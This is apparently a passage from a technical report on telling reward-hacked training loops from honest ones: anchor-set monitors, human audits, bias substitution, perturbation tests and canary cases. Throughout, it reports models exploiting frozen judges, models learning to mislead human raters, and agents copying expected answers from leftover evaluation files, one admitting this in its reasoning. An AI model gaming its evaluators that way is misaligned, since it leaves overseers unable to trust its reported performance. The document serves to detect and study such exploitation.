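Zhou's five-iteration run gives a rough idea of what a direct test would find. Suppose the 512 training answers before the first update passed at a rate of 0.72, and the 2,048 answers in the next four iterations passed at 0.90. With the settings used earlier, ADWIN's threshold for comparing the two groups is about 0.14, so it would detect the rise of 0.18, drop the older verdicts, and probably raise no further alarm. With only the 128 test answers from each iteration, the threshold would be about 0.26, and ADWIN would miss the rise too.

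## Which measurements can tell an exploited fixed point from an honest one?

A measurement can distinguish the two kinds of fixed point only if its result would probably differ between them. The tutor's pass rate fails this test because it is 0.94 in both the honest loop, where 94% of answers are correct, and the exploited loop, where 20% are. Before running any other check, developers can estimate how probable each result would be in an honest loop and in an exploited one.

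### Anchor sets

An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels, which the current judge re-scores periodically. Li built a monitor around one to help on-call teams tell whether a product's scores fell because the product got worse or because somebody changed the judge. The anchor items and their labels never change, so only a change in the judge can alter its scores on them.

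Li's monitor runs two tests side by side. The main test watches the product. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the test raises an alarm if the average for any topic and criterion seems to have fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level. The anchor test watches the strong judge, which in the main configuration re-scores one of 200 anchors after every five items. If y is the judge's score for the anchor and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the test computes

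g = (y − h + 1)/2

which is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. The average of g over all the anchors before monitoring began is the baseline, g₀.

The anchor test works like a series of bets. For each criterion, one imaginary gambler bets that the judge has become harsher, and another bets that it has become more lenient. Both start with one unit of money. Each re-scoring multiplies the first gambler's money by

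1 + b·(g₀ − g)

where b is a stake that depends only on earlier results. The second gambler's formula has the opposite sign. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages g₀, so the bets are fair and neither gambler can expect to gain. Suppose instead that g₀ is 0.5, the stake is 1, and a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 below its human label. Then g is 0.4, each re-scoring multiplies the first gambler's money by 1.1, and after 49 re-scorings it has grown more than a hundredfold.

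With five criteria there are ten gamblers, and the test raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 units, which is 100 times the starting sum. In a fair game, each gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that amount, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs and however often the team checks it.

The two tests together produce one of three verdicts. If neither raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the anchor test raises one, the verdict is "judge", unless the main test raised its own alarm more than a set number of items earlier (300 in the final configuration). Otherwise, the verdict is "system", meaning the product. The allowance is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main test may react first.

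Li tested the monitor on streams of 1,200 rated assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with any change starting at item 300. In one experiment, a different Gemini model silently replaced the original judge and scored slightly more generously, by at most 0.072 on any criterion. The monitor detected the replacement in 60 of 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. In another experiment, the judge received a stricter prompt, and in half of the 120 runs the product also got worse. The monitor attributed the change to the judge in 110 runs and to the product in the other 10. Li counts "judge" as the correct answer in all 120 runs, because the main test's alarm can't be trusted until someone has checked the new judge.

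Older methods did much worse on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry's usual practice, checks for a change at the 5% level after every new score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed, because each of its many checks could produce one. A Page-Hinkley detector with a calibrated threshold detected the more generous judge in only 8% of runs, no more often than it raised false alarms.

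On a second dataset, of summaries, Li's monitor detected the generous judge in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed the stricter prompt in all 120. The z-test had a false-alarm rate of 67% on that dataset, and Page-Hinkley detected the generous judge in 40% of runs. The generous judge was a subtle change, and small anchor sets rarely caught it. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, Li's monitor detected it in 7% of runs on either dataset.

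### Anchors and a frozen judge

If the tutor's company runs this monitor while the tutor learns to exploit a frozen judge, the anchor scores stay the same because the items, their human labels and the judge do not change. The main test checks for falling scores, and the tutor's scores have risen, so apart from false alarms the monitor will return "none". This is an inference from Li's proof that only a change in the judge can move the anchor scores, as Li did not test a judge that a policy had learned to exploit. The monitor would also return "none" for an honest loop with a frozen judge, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

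The anchors also measure the judge's error rate, but only on the anchors themselves. In Zhou's experiment, an anchor set made from the early answers would have shown a false-positive rate of 65% both before and after training, even though the same judge accepted 89% of the later wrong answers.

Anchors would help detect whether the judge itself had grown more lenient on items like them. In the RECURSE run, for example, an anchor set that included mediocre work with human scores would have shown that the judge was becoming more lenient. The change would also have stayed visible after training settled, because Li's baseline was set before monitoring began and, unlike ADWIN's window, never updates. Li notes that the test pools all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that has changed only on programming questions, for example. Li also notes that if people's standards shift, the old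 labels become a poor reference and the company has to relabel the anchors.

Developers also have to keep the anchors out of training, because a judge can become useless even as its agreement with a fixed set of labels improves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference scores on a 1-to-5 scale. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, the system silently filled in a 3 for everything, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system chose this version as the best.

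Later instructions suited the items used for tuning much better than the rest. The judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of 15 tuning items but on only 51.9% of all 54. (For the other 39 items, the reference scores came from a model that Wahi had calibrated on the human ones.)

### Human audits of current outputs

A *human audit* collects new human labels for a random sample of the policy's current outputs. Its result depends directly on q, the true share of good outputs, so even a very small audit can distinguish the two loops.

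Suppose people check five of the tutor's answers. If q = 0.94, the probability that at least four are correct is

5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.97

If q = 0.20, the same calculation gives 0.007, so the likelihood ratio is about 144 in favour of the honest loop. A year without a drift alarm left a team's initial 20% suspicion of exploitation unchanged. The team would lower it to about 0.2% if four or more were correct, and raise it to 89% if three or fewer were.

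Five labels are enough to tell these two loops apart only because their shares of correct answers differ so much. If 60% of a loop's answers were correct, a random sample of five would contain at least four correct answers about a third of the time. A sample of 100 with 94 correct answers narrows the plausible range for the true share to roughly 88% to 97%.

Rare exploits need larger samples. If 1% of outputs contain a particular exploit, the chance that a sample of n outputs contains no example of it is 0.99ⁿ, so a team must label 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. The labeller still has to recognise it.

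Small declines are expensive to detect too. Suppose the company knows that 90% of answers used to be correct and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of labels it needs is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 316

If the figure of 90% is itself an estimate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 686 labels.

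A good enough judge can reduce the number of labels needed. Li's main test uses prediction-powered inference, which takes the cheap judge's average over all items and corrects it by the average difference between the cheap and strong judges on a sample. If people replaced the strong judge and the cheap judge's verdicts were plentiful, the method would need about 35% fewer labels for a given precision in the honest loop. In the exploited loop, it would need about 28% more labels than ignoring the cheap judge. The estimate is correct on average in both loops because the labels come from current outputs.

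New prompts without new labels don't have the same effect. Wahi's largest test set had 100 contracts, 81 used to improve the agent's prompt and 19 held out. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 and 10.5 on the 19, which Wahi takes as evidence that the improvement generalised. The result suggests that the agent had not memorised the 81 contracts, but a language model graded both groups, and a trick that works on the judge for one contract may well work for another. The rise in Zhou's pass rate was also on test questions that the policy had not trained on.

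Zhou suggests deciding before training which loops most need labels by multiplying the judge's initial false-positive rate by the policy's initial share of wrong answers. For the Qwen policy behind the tutor's figures, the product is 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51. A Llama policy with a stricter judge, which initially accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, showed a weaker form of the same exploitation. The product ranked Zhou's settings by how severe the exploitation later became. A team can use it to estimate the risk of exploitation before training, but not to determine whether a particular run has reached an exploited fixed point or an honest one.

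### Can the labellers be fooled as well?

The calculations so far assume that people recognise a wrong answer when they see one. If they make the same mistakes as the judge, an audit loses most of its value. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and also some of the wrong ones:

| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | Approval rate, honest loop | Approval rate, exploited loop | Likelihood ratio when at least 4 of 5 are approved |
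|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 20% | 144 |
| 30% | 96% | 44% | 8 |
| 60% | 98% | 68% | 2 |
| 93% | 99.6% | 94% | 1.03 |

In the last row, people accept wrong answers as readily as the exploited judge does. Collecting more labels would make the estimated approval rate more precise, but a rate of 94% could still mean either that many answers are correct or that raters readily accept wrong ones. The judge's pass rate is ambiguous in the same way.

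*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training a model on human feedback made raters' mistakes more common and made the model better at convincing people of wrong answers. The study used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and compared the model before and after training. The raters came from universities and the freelance site Upwork. To measure how often they approved wrong answers, the study used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that neither benefited from easier questions.

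*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that assistants used more misleading language as their ratings rose. After training on feedback, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In its Marketplace benchmark, the trained assistants used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements.

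Labels can also be wrong when the raters judged correctly. In one of Wahi's systems, reviewers marked contracts as violating company rules, but the software that loaded their decisions recorded a contract as compliant whenever certain text was missing. One such contract lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked the report as a mistake, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

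This objection is a good reason to distrust quick approval ratings, but a careful audit can avoid much of the problem. The company can give its raters what the judge lacked, such as an answer key, a computer to run the code, or an hour instead of a minute. It can measure the raters' error rate by including answers it already knows to be right or wrong, provided these are as persuasive as the policy's own. It can also keep the audit labels out of the reward, so that the policy isn't trained to fool the raters.

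Expert raters catch faults that automated judges miss. Wahi describes a program that kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the human expert gave it 1. An audit needs raters whose mistakes differ from the judge's. Zhou's panel of three automated judges didn't meet this requirement, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers.

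When answers have an exact form, a computer can do the audit, as in Zhou's experiment. Zhou calls the secret answer key a "hidden anchor", but unlike Li's anchor set, it is used to check the current policy's answers, so it works as an audit.

### Why old outputs can't stand in for current ones

Fixed test sets are cheaper than audits because a company pays for the labels once. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed test set can reliably show whether a correction to a judge has worked.

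They consider developers who discover that a reward model favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, and edit it to remove the preference. The policy then trains against the edited judge. The edit may work, or it may push the policy toward another feature that the judge overrates, such as a confident tone. They call this second outcome *bias substitution*. The edit may also go too far and lower true quality without such a shift. Finally, it may improve quality but also move the policy toward another irrelevant feature.

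Their first theorem constructs four reference policies that lead to the four different outcomes, while the test items, both versions of the judge, the true quality of every item and the strength of the KL penalty stay the same. Every statistic that developers could compute from the test items, including the judge's accuracy and its correlation with true quality, is the same in all four cases, so a larger or better-labelled test set doesn't help tell them apart.

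The earlier example with a KL penalty shows why. At λ = 0.025, exploits grew from 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs to 96% of the trained policy's. If they had started at one output in a billion, they would have reached about 0.002%. The judge gives the same scores to any fixed set of items in both cases, but the first loop is exploited and the second is honest.

The theorem is about edited reward models, so applying it to Li's anchors is again an inference. But an anchor set is a fixed collection of items, and the judge's scores on it don't depend on what the policy now writes. Lamparth and colleagues describe their test distribution as non-performative in Perdomo's sense, meaning that it doesn't respond to the model in use.

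A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they measure true quality and the irrelevant features on the outputs of policies trained against the old and the new judge. They still need some way to measure true quality, and they can rule out substitution only for the features they thought to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues also produced bias substitution in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

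| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses, as the developers wanted, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and TriviaQA accuracy did not change, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

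Such checks are rare in published work. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases of this kind, and none reported enough to show that the correction worked. Twelve showed that true quality improved on the policy's own outputs but did not report what happened to other irrelevant features.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes an output in a way that shouldn't affect its quality and checks whether the judge's score changes. If an answer loses much of its score when its numbered list is turned into plain paragraphs, the judge was probably rewarding the list.

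Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) turn this into a procedure in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. For each output, their software writes five versions that change the format, for example by removing headings or bullet points, but keep the length within 5% of the original. It writes five more that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to the main points. Automatic checks discard versions whose meaning has drifted too far. Human raters checked 100 examples of each type and agreed that 87% were equivalent to the original.

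Let F be the average drop in the judge's score when the format changes, and C the average drop when the content changes. The test flags an output as gaming the judge if

F / (F + C)

is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the experiments. (The formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.) In one legitimate example, the judge gave 8.1 out of 10 and people gave 7.9. F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so the ratio was 0.35 and the test did not flag it. In an example of gaming, the judge gave 8.2 to a repetitive answer full of bullet points that people rated 5.1. F was 0.31, but C was −0.12, because changing the content had raised the score.

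The formula is flawed, because the paper states that the ratio lies between 0 and 1, but in the second example it is 1.63. If C had been −0.35, the ratio would have been negative and the test would have missed an output whose score depended heavily on its format. The content versions are also hard to interpret, because a good judge should give nearly the same score to a faithful paraphrase as to the original.

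Akter and colleagues tested the method on language models, using four tasks, two sizes of Llama model, two training methods and two frozen judges. Three people labelled each of 1,200 cases. They report that people agreed with 74.2% of the method's flags (precision) and that the method flagged 78.6% of the gaming that people had found (recall).

These figures are probably a little too high, because they are identical to the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, summaries scored by GPT-4. Elsewhere the paper gives a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% for the full system, which also contains a detector that compares the judge's scores with human ones and another that looks for invalid reasoning. Without the perturbation test, precision falls to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%, so the test adds about four percentage points to each.

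The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for agents trained on games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for six detectors that did not perturb anything, so the figures don't show that perturbation works.

Even so, a flag is useful evidence. With a recall of 78.6% and the reported false-positive rate of 6.2%, it multiplies the odds that an output exploits the judge by about 13, and the absence of a flag divides them by about 4. But these figures apply only to the mix of exploits in the experiment. When Akter and colleagues built cases that don't depend on format, the perturbation test alone caught 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations. At the same false-positive rate, the absence of a flag from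 this test would lower the odds of a confident fabrication by less than a tenth.

Zhou's exploits are among these hard cases because the mistakes were in the arithmetic, not the layout. Changing the format would leave the mistakes in place and probably wouldn't change the score, so a perturbation test would probably give similar results in the tutor's two loops.

The detector that compares the judge's scores with human scores caught 67% to 71% of the same hard cases. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between the two sets of scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. This comparison requires human scores for current outputs, so it is a form of human audit. Mahmoud's self-internalization gap doesn't require human scores, but it misses any fault that the rubric leaves out.

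### Disturbing a settled loop

A settled loop shows nothing new unless someone interferes with it, so developers can change something on purpose and watch how the loop responds. Gower-Winter and colleagues did this with the checkerboard pattern, which they compare to an A/B test.

The informative measurement is the trial model's loss while it is deployed, not where retraining goes afterward. In Miller's example, if developers deploy θ = 1 as a trial and then resume retraining, θ returns to 0 whether 0 is the worst model or the best. The return shows only that 0 is stable, which the developers already knew.

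The speed of the return also shows how strongly the data respond to the model, which developers can't measure while the loop is at rest. Each change in θ is three quarters of the previous one when ε = 0.75, and one quarter when ε = 0.25.

The most direct way to disturb an agent-judge loop is to block a suspected exploit. Wahi's agents had access to a file system while reviewing contracts, and in early runs it still held the results of previous evaluations. Some agents found these files, read the expected answer and copied it. They scored 100% on 47 cases. When Wahi reran the same instructions without tools or old files, the score was 68.1%. Across six test sets, the runs with the exploit all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

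An honest agent that didn't need the files would have kept its score, so a 32-point drop is strong evidence of exploitation. It isn't conclusive, because taking away tools can also hurt an agent that used them properly. Here, one agent confirmed the exploit by describing in its recorded reasoning how it copied the expected text. The test sets were small and each pass rate came from a single run, but repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case.

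Another option is to make the tutor's judge commit to its own answer first. If its error rates then matched those in Zhou's experiment, the pass rate would stay at about 0.91 in the honest loop and fall to about 0.20 in the exploited one.

Developers can also disturb the loop with tasks that nobody can honestly complete. Wahi calls these "canary cases" and discovered their value by accident. One of the 47 contract cases had a faulty answer key, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible review would do this, so the runs that scored 100% must have got the answer some other way. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same principle to coding tasks, altering them so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. It found that leading models of the time cheated frequently, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

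The tutor's company could try something similar by leaving a necessary number out of a maths problem. The tutor should then reply that the problem can't be solved, so any definite answer that the judge passes is a mistake by both the tutor and the judge, and no human has to label the answers. Many such mistakes would be strong evidence against the judge, but the company learns less if there are none, because the tutor may exploit the judge only on ordinary problems.

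Canaries and clean reruns would in principle miss another of Wahi's exploits, because it involved no stolen answers. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave certain terms a lot of weight. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent would have written the same passage in a clean environment, and it would still have failed an impossible case. The agent's precision in finding actual defects had not changed, which exposed the exploit.
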